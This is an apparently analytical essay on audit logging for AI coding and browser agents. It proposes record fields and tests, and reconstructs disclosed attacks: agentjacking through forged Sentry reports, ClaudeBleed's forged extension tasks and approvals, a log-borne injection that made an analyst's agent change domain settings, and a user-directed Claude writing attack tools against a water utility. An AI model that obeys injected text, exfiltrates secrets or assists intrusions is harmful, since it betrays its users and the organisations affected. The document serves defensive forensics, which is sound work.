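VentureBeat recommends scanning copied projects for agent settings before anyone opens them, and raising an alert if they define an MCP server that the company has not approved. In the Mitiga attack, the malicious package restores the attacker's address each time Claude Code loads, so VentureBeat tells responders to remove the package's script before closing the case.

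In the water-utility case, the attacker was Claude's user and gave it instructions directly, so there was no prompt injection. Claude wrote 17,000 lines of attack tools, identified a server that managed industrial equipment without being told to look for one, and unsuccessfully tried lists of passwords on it. VentureBeat calls this a confused deputy as well, but Claude apparently had no authority over the utility's systems that the attacker lacked.

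The suggested alert for that row would trigger after more than five requests in an hour to generate credentials for internal services. It also depends on having Claude's logs. VentureBeat does not say whose account the attacker used. If the attacker used their own account, the utility had no such logs to search.

None of the other three attacks depends on an agent reading hostile text while it works. The matrix therefore has no row for the ticket, a hostile web page, a poisoned tool description or a plugin that changes after review. It also has no column for the record an investigator would need afterwards, or for a way to check that the record exists.

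### A fuller matrix

The matrix below covers the four classes of attack on coding agents and the three on browser agents. The column on existing logs lists what EDR and Anthropic's products record with default settings, unless otherwise noted. Other agents may log more or less.

| Attack class and entry point | Authority used | What existing logs show | What is missing | Record needed | Where to capture it | How to test that it exists |
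|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository files and rule files | The developer's account | Commands the agent ran (EDR); who committed the file (git) | Which version of the file the agent loaded | Path, commit, author and hash of each rule file; any change to the agent's settings | The harness, when it assembles the prompt | Change a harmless line in a rule file and look for the new hash in the next session |
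| Issues, pull requests and comments | The developer's account, or an automated job's secrets | A call to an unnamed MCP tool and the size of the result | The text the agent received, including hidden text, and its author | The exact text, its hash, its author and the author's role in the project | The harness, when the result arrives, using the tracker's data on authorship | Have the agent read a harmless ticket from an outside account, edit the ticket, and look for the original text and author |
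| Tool descriptions and results | The developer's account, or the server's token | That a tool ran and whether it worked | The description the model read, and what the server did | Text and hash of every tool definition; the server's identity; the token used | The harness, at each connection; the server, for the token | Change one word of a test server's description and look for a new hash |
| Plugins and skills that change after review | The user's account | The plugin's hashed name, and sometimes the version it declares | The code on the disk | A hash of the installed files beside the approved one | A program outside the agent, after installation and at each start | Edit one file of a test plugin, keep its version number, and look for a mismatch |
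| Instructions in page content, email or posts | The user's logged-in sessions | Prompts, calls and results, without images, if an owner enables the Compliance API | Screenshots, and who supplied each part of the page | The page's address, the screenshot and the source of each element | The browser, before it converts the page to text | Show the agent harmless text in an image and in a frame from another domain, and look for both |
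| Data or authority carried from one site to another | The user's accounts on both sites | Ordinary visits to both sites | The link between text read on one site and text entered on the other | The text's origin, carried through summaries into forms; the destination | The browser and the harness together | Have the agent copy a harmless phrase between two test sites and look for both origins in one record |
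| Extensions that pose as the user | The agent's powers, in some products including local files | A task that appears to come from the user | Which program submitted the task | Whether the task came from the user's input, a page's script or an extension, and which one | The browser, outside any page an extension can alter | Submit a harmless task from a test extension and look for the extension's identifier |

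The entry points and authority in the matrix come from disclosed attacks. The cells on existing logs rest mostly on Anthropic's documentation, but those in the last two rows are inferred from what it lists. Anthropic also documents that the logs omit authorship, images, tool definitions and the code behind a plugin. It is an inference that they lack the loaded version of a rule file, the link between two sites and the program behind a forged task.

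Several of the needed records resemble ones researchers have already proposed or built. SOPGuard labels text with its origin. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends hashing rule files and tool definitions and archiving screenshots. The other records and all seven tests are inferences from how disclosed attacks went unnoticed.

Where a record is captured matters because an attacker may control part of the system. In Plugin4Shell, the agents reported the approved version, so a program outside the agent has to check the files. Shah and Kathrotia likewise want ordinary harness code to write each record to a store that the agent can't modify, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

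Each test looks for the record itself because a setting can be misleading, as Elastic found with its Cursor hooks.

### The fields of a sufficient record

One common format could hold the evidence for all seven rows. Ten fields would cover it:

| Field | What to store | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Session, person, agent and model version | An identifier for each, and whether a person or an automated job started the session | To group the steps of one task and find other sessions that ran the same faulty version |
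| The user's request | The full text and the program that submitted it | To compare the agent's actions with the task, and to expose a forged task |
| Each item the agent read | Source, author, time, hash and a pointer to the exact text | To find who could have influenced the agent, and which other sessions read the same text |
| Tool call | The tool's name, arguments and result | Because one tool can open either a project file or a credentials file |
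| Approval | Who or what approved, what the dialog showed, and how often the agent used the approval | To check that the approved action is the one that ran |
| Credential used | Its identifier and permissions, but not the secret | To see whose authority the agent used and what to revoke |
| Destination | The address, and the account or repository there | Because an approved service can still deliver data to an attacker |
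| Resulting change | Hashes before and after, and the identifier of any commit or message | To undo the damage and trace its effect on later sessions |
| Configuration in force | Permission mode, rules, tool definitions and hashes of plugin code | To see whether an attacker had loosened the agent's limits beforehand |
| Policy decision | The rule, its version and the result, including refusals | To see why a control let the action through, or what it stopped |

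The approval field includes a count because a simple "yes" would not show that one approved action had run several times. Shah and Kathrotia cite research showing that this can happen when an agent retries a step or resumes after a crash, so someone who approved one payment might find that three were made.

With these fields, an investigator could start from the stranger's web address in the ticket example and work backwards:

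1. The destination field leads to the tool call that contacted the address.
2. The arguments of that call contain data from the credentials file, which an earlier call opened.
3. The list of items read before that call includes the ticket, and names an author outside the company.
4. The user's request asks only for a summary.
5. The pointer retrieves the ticket as the agent received it, even if the stranger has since edited it.
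6. A search for the ticket's hash finds other sessions that read the same text.

This shows that the ticket was in the prompt before the theft, but not that it caused the theft. An investigator could rerun the session without the ticket and see whether the agent still opened the file. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) uses this kind of replay to attribute blame among groups of AI agents and robots. Its replays are exact only when the model, its tools and its surroundings behave identically each time. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, an investigator could only repeat the session many times and estimate how much difference the ticket made.

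In long sessions, the harness replaces old messages with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which summaries kept on average only 17% of the limits users set. The record should therefore show which items went into each summary and which instructions it dropped.

Marking a summary as untrusted whenever any of its sources is untrusted would be safe, but a single untrusted ticket could then cause a whole day's work to be marked untrusted. Summarising trusted and untrusted text separately is one way to avoid this.

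### A sample log entry

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical credential theft much like the one in the ticket example. The theft goes unnoticed for days because the logs show only normal tool calls. The paper identifies three separate failures: nothing limited which files the agent could read, nobody checked the MCP server before installing it, and no record linked the reading of the credentials to the outgoing request.

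To address the last failure, the paper gives a sample entry for a single call that reads a project file. The entry records the session, the user, the model and the agent's version. It also records the step of the agent's plan behind the call, the policy that allowed the call, and the capability token, which is a permission limited to certain resources and a certain time. Another field counts changes to the plan since the user approved it. That count could help in the ticket example, where a task that began as a summary came to include reading credentials.

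The entry contains a hash of the user's request but not the text. A hash is a short string that a program computes from data, and any change to the data produces a different string. An investigator can use the hash to confirm that a stored copy of the request is genuine, but can't recover the request from it. Chen and colleagues recommend hashing a tool's arguments and outputs to limit how much private data the log holds. With only those hashes, an investigator could prove that the agent read something but couldn't learn what it read. Their sample entry also gives the file's path in plain text, which is more useful.

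The paper presents the entry as an illustration that nobody has tested in production. Its review of 50 papers also suggests that little work exists on this problem. None of the ten benchmarks examined measured how much of an agent's activity operators could audit.

### Hashes and pointers

Shah and Kathrotia also keep the full text, but in a separate store that is encrypted or restricts who can read it. The audit record holds a hash of the text and a pointer to it. In the ticket example, most analysts could search for the ticket's hash and see that the agent opened a credentials file. Only a few people would need access to the file's contents.

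An ordinary hash can reveal short or predictable text, because someone can hash likely values and compare the results. For fixed identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest a keyed hash, which nobody can reproduce without the secret key.

This design keeps the audit records small. Records averaged 524 bytes in tests, so a session with 1,000 records would need about half a megabyte. A company with 10,000 such sessions a day would add about 5 GB daily, not counting the stored text. Writing a record took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for most steps and 81.6 microseconds for a summary. As with Aegis, this delay is negligible compared with the model's response time.

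Auditing browser agents takes more storage. No one can retake a screenshot once the page has changed, so someone has to store the original. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that the screenshots for 1,000 steps would take hundreds of megabytes or more. Cropping images or storing only the parts that changed would reduce this, though a crop might remove the instruction that misled the agent.

A pointer also becomes useless if someone deletes the text behind it. If an agent saves something from the ticket in its memory, that text could influence a session months later. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want the original text kept for as long as the memory exists, which rules out deleting every transcript after 30 days, as Claude Code does by default. Keeping private material longer also adds to the privacy risk of session logs.

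### Integrity and completeness

A log with all ten fields is still weak evidence if someone could have altered it. Du and Chen argue that ordinary debugging logs don't establish who wrote an entry, what order the entries appeared in, or whether any are missing.

Hashes can protect the order. In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is record number i and H is the hash function. If someone later removes the record of the credentials file being opened, the hashes of all later records no longer match. But deleting the last ten records leaves a shorter chain that still passes verification, and someone who controls the whole store can recompute every hash. The company should therefore regularly send the latest hash to a system that the log's operators can't change.

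Du and Chen's design, *Audita*, does this for batches of messages. It combines their hashes in pairs until one remains, the Merkle root, which it publishes to everyone involved. Each message also carries its author's digital signature and the hashes of the earlier messages it acts on. After an incident, *Audita* sorts the messages into those that pass every check, those that fail one, and those that are missing but that another message refers to. Destroying a message therefore leaves visible uncertainty and does not clear anyone of blame.

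*Audita* treats a malicious message with a valid signature as the signer's own conduct. That makes sense when a dishonest company operates a robot, but not when a stranger's ticket has hijacked an agent. The list of earlier messages might not reveal the hijacking, because the agent supplies it and could leave out the ticket. The harness should record what was in the prompt, independently of what the agent reports.

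Text inside a tool's result can't be trusted to identify its own source. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The fix was for the harness to match each result to the call that produced it. The ticket author's name should likewise come from the tracker's account data, never from a line in the ticket that claims to be from a colleague.

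A hash chain can't reveal events that the harness never recorded. *Audita* assumes that agents influence one another only through the channel it records, and Shah and Kathrotia list unrecorded channels as an unsolved problem. Comparing independent logs is the best available check. If EDR shows the agent's process contacting an address and the session record has no matching call, either a tool did something the harness couldn't detect or the record is incomplete.

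### What the extra fields add

To test how much their fuller records help, Shah and Kathrotia ran 240 scripted agent sessions and planted a fault in half of them. The faults included injected instructions with a false source, summaries that dropped a user's limits, and approvals that the agent reused after an undo. The researchers then checked how often each kind of log revealed the fault and the step where it began.

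| Log | Faults detected (of 120) | False alarms (of 120) | Correct step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry records | 28 | 42 | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 | 16.7% |
| Full records, checked by fixed rules | 110 | 0 | 91.7% |
| Full records, with a model checking summaries too | 118 | 0 | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry records caused false alarms because they did not show approvals, so permitted actions looked suspicious. Removing the links between what the agent read and what it did reduced the share of correctly identified steps the most, from 98.3% to 48.3%. Removing the approval and undo records instead reduced it to 65.0%.

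These scores are weak evidence about real attacks, because the researchers chose the faults and designed the records to expose them. A fault outside their six types might leave no trace in the extra fields.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

Claude Code and Codex both export events through OpenTelemetry, so the common field names it has been drafting could bring these records to many products at once. The table compares the ten fields with the sample entry and with two OpenTelemetry drafts as they stood in April 2026: *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. A span is a record of one operation, such as a tool call.

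| Field | Sample entry from Chen and colleagues | OpenTelemetry, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Session, person, agent and model version | All included | Conversation, agent, version and model, but no person |
| The user's request | A hash | Optional, off by default |
| Each item the agent read | Trust labels and a hash of the output, but no author | Optional text, and an identifier for the data source, but no author or hash |
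| Tool call | Name, arguments and a hash of the result | Name; arguments and result optional |
| Approval | No separate field for a person's approval | None |
| Credential used | The capability token | None |
| Destination | Only within the arguments | The model's server; otherwise only within the arguments |
| Resulting change | Whether the call had side effects | Only what the tool's result shows |
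| Configuration in force | The policy's version | System instructions and tool definitions, both optional |
| Policy decision | The policy, its version and the result | None |

The drafts recommend recording the description of each tool the agent calls, but advise against recording all available definitions by default because the list can be large. A poisoned description might influence an agent that never calls that tool, and the default record would then omit it. A hash of the full list would take little space and would at least show an investigator that the list had changed.

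The conventions leave out prompts and outputs by default because of privacy and cost. For production use, OpenTelemetry recommends storing them elsewhere and recording a reference, as Shah and Kathrotia do. But the April draft still listed a common format for those references as future work, so two companies could both follow the advice and produce records that the same software can't read.

TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, points out that the conventions have no field for a person's approval and no way to link an approval to the action it permitted. Kube Agentic Networking, a group working on Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, has proposed filling another gap by having each check on an MCP call record whether the call was allowed and which rule decided that. This would cover the policy decision, but not what a person saw before clicking "yes".

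OpenTelemetry's AI conventions are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), which sells a database for this kind of record, OpenTelemetry added fields for tool definitions in version 1.38 and for MCP in version 1.39. In June 2026 the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository, and according to its *Moved* notice, it no longer maintains the old page. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that as of 21 August the new repository had no official release and still marked the conventions as in development. A company that builds its searches on today's field names may have to rewrite those searches.

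Vendors could add the missing fields now. Shah and Kathrotia note that existing tracing systems can carry the records they propose, so the obstacle is agreeing on what those records should contain.

### OWASP, NIST and CISA

OWASP's cheat sheet for coding with AI covers several of the ten fields, although it defines no log format. It recommends recording which developer approved each AI-generated change, along with the tool and model version. It also recommends keeping snapshots of MCP tool definitions, comparing them for changes, and watching for new or altered rule files. These measures would help with three of the matrix's four coding-agent rows.

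For agents that run in automated jobs, OWASP advises logging every action "with full context" but does not define the phrase. One team might log the pull request's text and author, while another might log only the job's commands. Only the first team could explain an attack like Comment and Control. OWASP's advice is also voluntary and mostly concerns coding agents.

Government guidance on logging largely predates these agents. Control AU-3 in the fifth revision of SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards body NIST, lists the basic contents of an audit record: the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the people or things involved. Guidance that Australia's cyber security agency published in 2024 with CISA and other partners adds details such as session identifiers, network addresses and the command that ran.

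A good EDR log of the ticket session could satisfy most of both lists by recording the time, the laptop, the developer's account, the agent's process and the outside address. Neither list specifically includes the text that led a program to act, since ordinary programs don't take instructions from the documents they open. An organisation could reasonably interpret "source" to include the ticket and its author, but a compliance auditor might accept the name of the process.

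The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* says NIST's frameworks are still relevant to the infrastructure around an agent. It calls the harness a natural place for logging because the agent's actions pass through it, but it assigns audit logs to deployers, the organisations that provide agents to users, and only "where appropriate". A deployer can turn on the logs a harness offers and decide how long to keep them. For most commercial agents, though, only the vendor can make the harness record the contents of an approval dialog or which program submitted a task.

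The forum also says that monitoring agents without compromising users' privacy requires new approaches. Storing sensitive text separately helps, but the company would still be collecting everything its employees type to an agent.

### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how they operated and identify risks. Other articles require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep the logs for at least six months.

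Du and Chen describe the logging duty as already in force, but the EU has postponed it. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists record-keeping under Article 12 among the duties the European Commission proposed to delay. The final law took effect in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it moved the start date for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for other high-risk systems to 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 12.

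Most coding agents will probably fall outside the duty even then. Annex III classifies systems by use, and PPC Land gives biometric identification, employment screening and credit scoring as examples. Summarising a bug report resembles none of these. A browser agent probably would not qualify when it books a hotel, but it might when a company uses it to screen job applicants, and an injection hidden in an applicant's CV would then be worth tracing.

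Where Article 12 does apply, it leaves most of the log's contents open, setting specific minimum fields only for remote biometric identification. The company screening applicants could record every decision its agent made and still not know who wrote the text that influenced one of them. That might not satisfy the law, because the general duty is to record events relevant to identifying risks, and a hidden instruction in a CV is such a risk.

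## What would the matrix have shown in two disclosed cases?

Tenet Security, in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), disclosed "agentjacking", an attack that redirects a coding agent through a false error report. A month earlier, LayerX had disclosed ClaudeBleed, the flaw in the Claude in Chrome extension. Both were research demonstrations, described in enough detail to work out which questions an investigator could answer from existing logs and which would need the fuller record.

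### Agentjacking

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from software. A website that uses it publishes a key, called a DSN, in its code so that visitors' browsers can send reports. Anyone who copies the key can send a false report, though the key doesn't let them read the project's data. If a developer later asked a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent would fetch the false report through Sentry's MCP server and run the attacker's command in it with the developer's permissions.

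The failed trust assumption was that text from Sentry's server came from Sentry itself or from a real fault in the company's software. In an interview with TechSpective (2026), Tenet's Barak Sternberg says that agents ran the command even when their system prompts included instructions to distrust tool output. He thinks the agents treat the fix as the result of their own investigation, so they do not apply the warning about outside data. This is an interpretation of the agents' behavior, not a measurement of what happened inside the models.

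Tenet found 2,388 organisations with usable keys. According to HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code*, 71 of them were in a ranking of the million most popular websites. Agents at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's test package. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that the technique worked with Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, on Windows, macOS and automated cloud pipelines. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) gives an overall success rate of 85%.

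These figures measure different things. The 2,388 organisations could receive a false report, but some may have no agent connected to Sentry. The 100 or so where an agent ran the package make up about 4% of them, so the 85% must refer to a narrower group, probably tests in which an agent read the report. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reports that one injection took over all the coding agents at a Fortune 100 company. Hackread says only that the company was among those where an assistant ran the test code. CPO Magazine also says it is unclear whether anyone has used the technique in a real attack.

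Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June 2026 and published its post on 9 June. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry accepted that the problem was real but made no fundamental change, saying the attack was "technically not defensible". It only filtered out one string, which would not stop a differently worded report.

Sentry has a point, because an error tracker has to accept text from strangers' browsers, and no filter can reliably identify which text a model will follow as instructions. But Sentry's MCP server could still mark which parts of a result came from the submitted report. A model might ignore the mark, but the harness could record it.

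### Reconstructing the agentjacking case

The table assumes that the developer used Claude Code and that the company had turned on the tool's event export. "Stated" means the fact appears in the disclosure or in coverage of it. "Documented" means the fact follows from the vendor's documentation, and "inferred" means it follows from how such tools normally work.

| Question | Answer in this case | Existing logs that could answer it | Existing logs that could not | Field that would answer it |
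|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the user ask? | Stated: to investigate unresolved Sentry errors | Documented: the export, if prompt text is on; the local transcript, for 30 days by default | Documented: the default export, which gives only the prompt's length. Inferred: EDR | The user's request |
| What redirected the agent? | Stated: a false error report. Unknown: who would send one in a real attack | Documented: Claude Code's traces, with content turned on. Inferred: Sentry, while it keeps the report | Documented: the default export, which gives the size of an unnamed tool's result | Each item the agent read |
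| What did it do? | Stated: it ran a command that downloaded and started a package | Documented: the export, if tool details are on. Inferred: EDR, for the processes | Documented: the default export, which shows only that the shell tool ran | Tool call; resulting change |
| Under whose authority? | Stated: the developer's. Unknown: how many developers approved the command themselves | Documented: the export, for the source of each approval. Inferred: EDR, for the account | Inferred: Sentry, which has no view of the developer's machine | Approval; credential used; configuration in force |
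| What left the organisation? | Stated: details of which secrets were within reach | Inferred: a gateway, for the destination, and for the content if it can decrypt it | Inferred: the agent's own log, because the package made the connection | Destination, but only with evidence from outside the harness |

The answer to the second question exposes a weakness in the matrix. For tool descriptions and results, the matrix requires the tool's definition, the server's identity and the token used, but all of these would have been genuine in this case. The investigator would need the text of the result, which the matrix requires only for issues and comments. The matrix should require it for every tool that returns text from outside.

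The author field also needs a broader definition. An issue tracker records which account filed a ticket, but a Sentry key identifies only the project that receives a report. For a Sentry report, the most useful entry would be "anyone with the public key". An investigator would then know that the text was untrusted, even without knowing who wrote it.

That entry has to be preserved when another agent rewrites the text. Sentry documents that its MCP server lets a coding agent ask Seer, Sentry's own AI agent, to find an error's cause and propose a fix. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes an August 2026 demonstration in which Seer adopted a false fix from a planted report and passed it to a coding agent. A record naming only Seer as the source would make the attacker's text look like Sentry's advice.

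The harness would also miss the connections the package made in the final step, though it could record the command that started the package. An investigator would need EDR or a gateway log to find the receiving server, and a shared time or process identifier to link that record to the session. In Tenet's tests, the package checked for secrets in environment variables (settings that a program inherits when it starts) and measured the size of configuration files. HEAL Security reports that the package sent back only this kind of information, so the tests showed that the credentials were accessible but did not take them.

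Neither Sentry nor Anthropic could have assembled this record alone. Sternberg points out that Sentry can't see what happens in a customer's agent session after the data leaves Sentry's server, and that Anthropic doesn't know enough about a company's business to judge every session.

### ClaudeBleed

Claude in Chrome accepted messages from scripts on Claude's website. It checked which site a message came from but not which program had sent it, and another extension could run a script on that site without special permissions. The failed trust assumption was that a message from Claude's website came from Anthropic or the user.

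LayerX built an extension that got Claude to share a restricted Google Drive file with an outsider, send an email and take code from a private GitHub repository. In a fourth demonstration, Claude summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message. LayerX does not report how many attempts it made or how many succeeded. The Chrome Web Store listed Claude's extension at more than 3 million users, according to VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*, but a victim would also have needed to install the attacker's extension.

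LayerX reported the flaw in version 1.0.69 on 27 April 2026. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the problem and that a coming release would remove the part of the extension that accepted these messages. Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept that part but required approval for more actions. The approval request appeared in Claude's side panel, where another extension could not click it.

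LayerX found that this did not protect users who had chosen "Act without asking", and that an attacker could sometimes get around it even in the default mode. CyberScoop reports that LayerX researcher Aviad Gispan could still take over the agent in some scenarios. Manifold's forged tasks in July showed that version 1.0.80 still did not verify who was making a request.

### Reconstructing ClaudeBleed

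This table follows the Google Drive demonstration. It assumes the company had enabled Anthropic's Compliance API for Claude in Chrome, a feature still in beta in October 2026. Whether a company could have used it in May is unknown.

| Question | Answer in this case | Existing logs that could answer it | Existing logs that could not | Field that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the user ask? | Stated: nothing, because the extension submitted the task | None identified | Documented: the Compliance API, which includes the prompt but lists no field for the program that sent it | The user's request, including the program that submitted it |
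| What redirected the agent? | Stated: another extension's script on Claude's website | Inferred: a list of installed extensions, which could narrow the search | Inferred: EDR, because the messages stayed inside the browser | The program that submitted the request |
| What did it do? | Stated: it opened a file and shared it with an outsider | Documented: the Compliance API, for tool calls and results. Inferred: Google Drive, for the change in sharing | Documented: the Compliance API, for what the page looked like, because it omits images | Tool call; each item the agent read; resulting change |
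| Under whose authority? | Stated: the user's Google account. Unknown: how the logs would label a forged approval | Inferred: Google Drive, for the account | Inferred: Google Drive, for whether the user or the agent acted | Credential used; approval |
| What left the organisation? | Stated: access to the file. Unknown: whether a real outsider would download it | Inferred: Google Drive, for the outsider's account | Inferred: DLP on the laptop, because Google already held the file | Destination |

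The first row would mislead an investigator most. The compliance transcript would probably show a request to share a file, then the agent sharing it. Comparing the request with the action, which helps in the Sentry case, would find no mismatch. The investigator would have to learn from the user, or from a record of the sending program, that the request was false.

An approval entry could mislead in the same way. LayerX found that Claude did not firmly tie an approval to a particular action, and LayerX's extension could supply approvals as if it were the user. The log would need to record where each approval came from as well as what it permitted. Version 1.0.70 moved the approval request to the side panel, which made an approval there better evidence that a person had made the decision, at least in sessions where the panel still showed the request.

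The extension could also change the page that Claude was reading, so that sharing a file looked like a harmless action. An investigator who opened Google Drive later would see the normal labels. A screenshot from the session would show what Claude saw, but the altered label might look like Google's own unless the browser also recorded that an extension had changed the page.

### Did security tools miss these attacks?

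Tenet calls agentjacking "invisible to every security control". It argues that every action in the attack was authorised, so tools that look for unauthorised behaviour could not detect it. The test package's messages to Tenet show that nothing at those organisations stopped the package before it sent them. But they can't show whether any tool logged the activity or raised an alert, because that evidence would be in the organisations' own systems.

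EDR would normally record a shell starting a package manager, and a gateway would log a connection to an unfamiliar server. Tenet's claim is easier to defend if "invisible" means hard to distinguish from ordinary work, since developers install packages all the time. Tenet's test package was also relatively unobtrusive. EDR would have more to detect if malware read whole credentials files and uploaded them.

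The word "authorised" also doesn't fit every action well. The developer had asked the agent to investigate an error and had given it access to a command line, but that doesn't mean anyone at the company had approved this package. A company that allowed only approved packages, or restricted where a developer's tools could connect, might have stopped the attack without understanding the agent's reasoning.

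Tenet Security sells a detection product, so it has a commercial reason to go further. Its post concludes that the attack can now be caught only in the agent's runtime. A company sales sheet lists "WAF & EDR Blind" as the last stage of agentjacking (a WAF is a web application firewall) and then presents the product.

LayerX, which also sells security products, claims more modestly that ClaudeBleed is "difficult to detect or attribute". It reports no test of any security tool. Its experiment suggests that detection was possible. The researchers could not see Claude's side panel, so they confirmed that their commands had worked by looking for sent emails and shared files. A company can look for the same effects, and VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious add-ons hijack AI actions* advises monitoring Gmail, Drive and GitHub for unusual activity. The deleted email would be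 harder to find in the user's mailbox, though the company's mail server might still have a record of sending it.

The claim about attribution is better supported. Google's records would show the user's account, and the task would probably appear in Claude's transcript as the user's. VentureBeat recommends searching for extensions that can run scripts on Claude's website and raising an alert when someone installs one. That could identify suspicious extensions, but many ordinary extensions run on every site, and an extension that has access may not have used it.

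### What the record would not have stopped

Even a perfect record of the Sentry case would probably have reached an investigator too late to prevent a theft, because a malicious package could read and send credentials within moments of starting. The company could not recover what the attacker had already taken, but it could limit further damage by using the record to decide which keys to revoke and by searching for the false report's hash to find other sessions in which an agent had read it.

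Only a control that acted before or while the package ran could have stopped it. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* explains that Claude Code needs two separate limits to protect credentials files. A deny rule keeps the agent's own file-reading tool from opening them, and a sandbox does the same for programs that the agent starts from a shell. The package in the Sentry case was such a program, so only the sandbox would have applied to it. Neither limit on file access would necessarily have hidden secrets in environment variables.

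Vaughan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, proposes a hook for Codex that blocks a call when a Sentry report contains text resembling a shell command. Vaughan calls this a guardrail rather than a complete barrier. Some legitimate reports would also trigger the hook, because an error in a build script may well include the command that failed.

The harness could enforce a broader rule if it checked the audit record's fields before each action. For example, it could ask for approval whenever the agent tried to run a command after reading text that anyone could have written. This would have interrupted the attack in the Sentry case, but it would also interrupt much of the work developers use the connection for, which is reading an error report, changing the code and running the tests.

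The main fix for ClaudeBleed had to come from Anthropic. LayerX recommended authenticating each request, accepting messages only from named extensions, and limiting each approval to one use for one action. A company could restrict which extensions its employees install, and VentureBeat advises turning off "Act without asking". Turning it off would have helped with version 1.0.70, but not in the cases where LayerX bypassed the default mode.

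Keeping the exact text of an attack also creates a risk. In another part of the August demonstration, a Cloudflare firewall blocked a hostile request and copied its text into a log. When an analyst asked Claude Code to review the event, the agent followed instructions in the text and changed the settings for the company's web domain. SecurityWeek reports that this worked nine times out of ten. Injections saved in an audit store could mislead an investigator's agent in the same way, so an agent that searches the store should not also have permission to change the company's systems.
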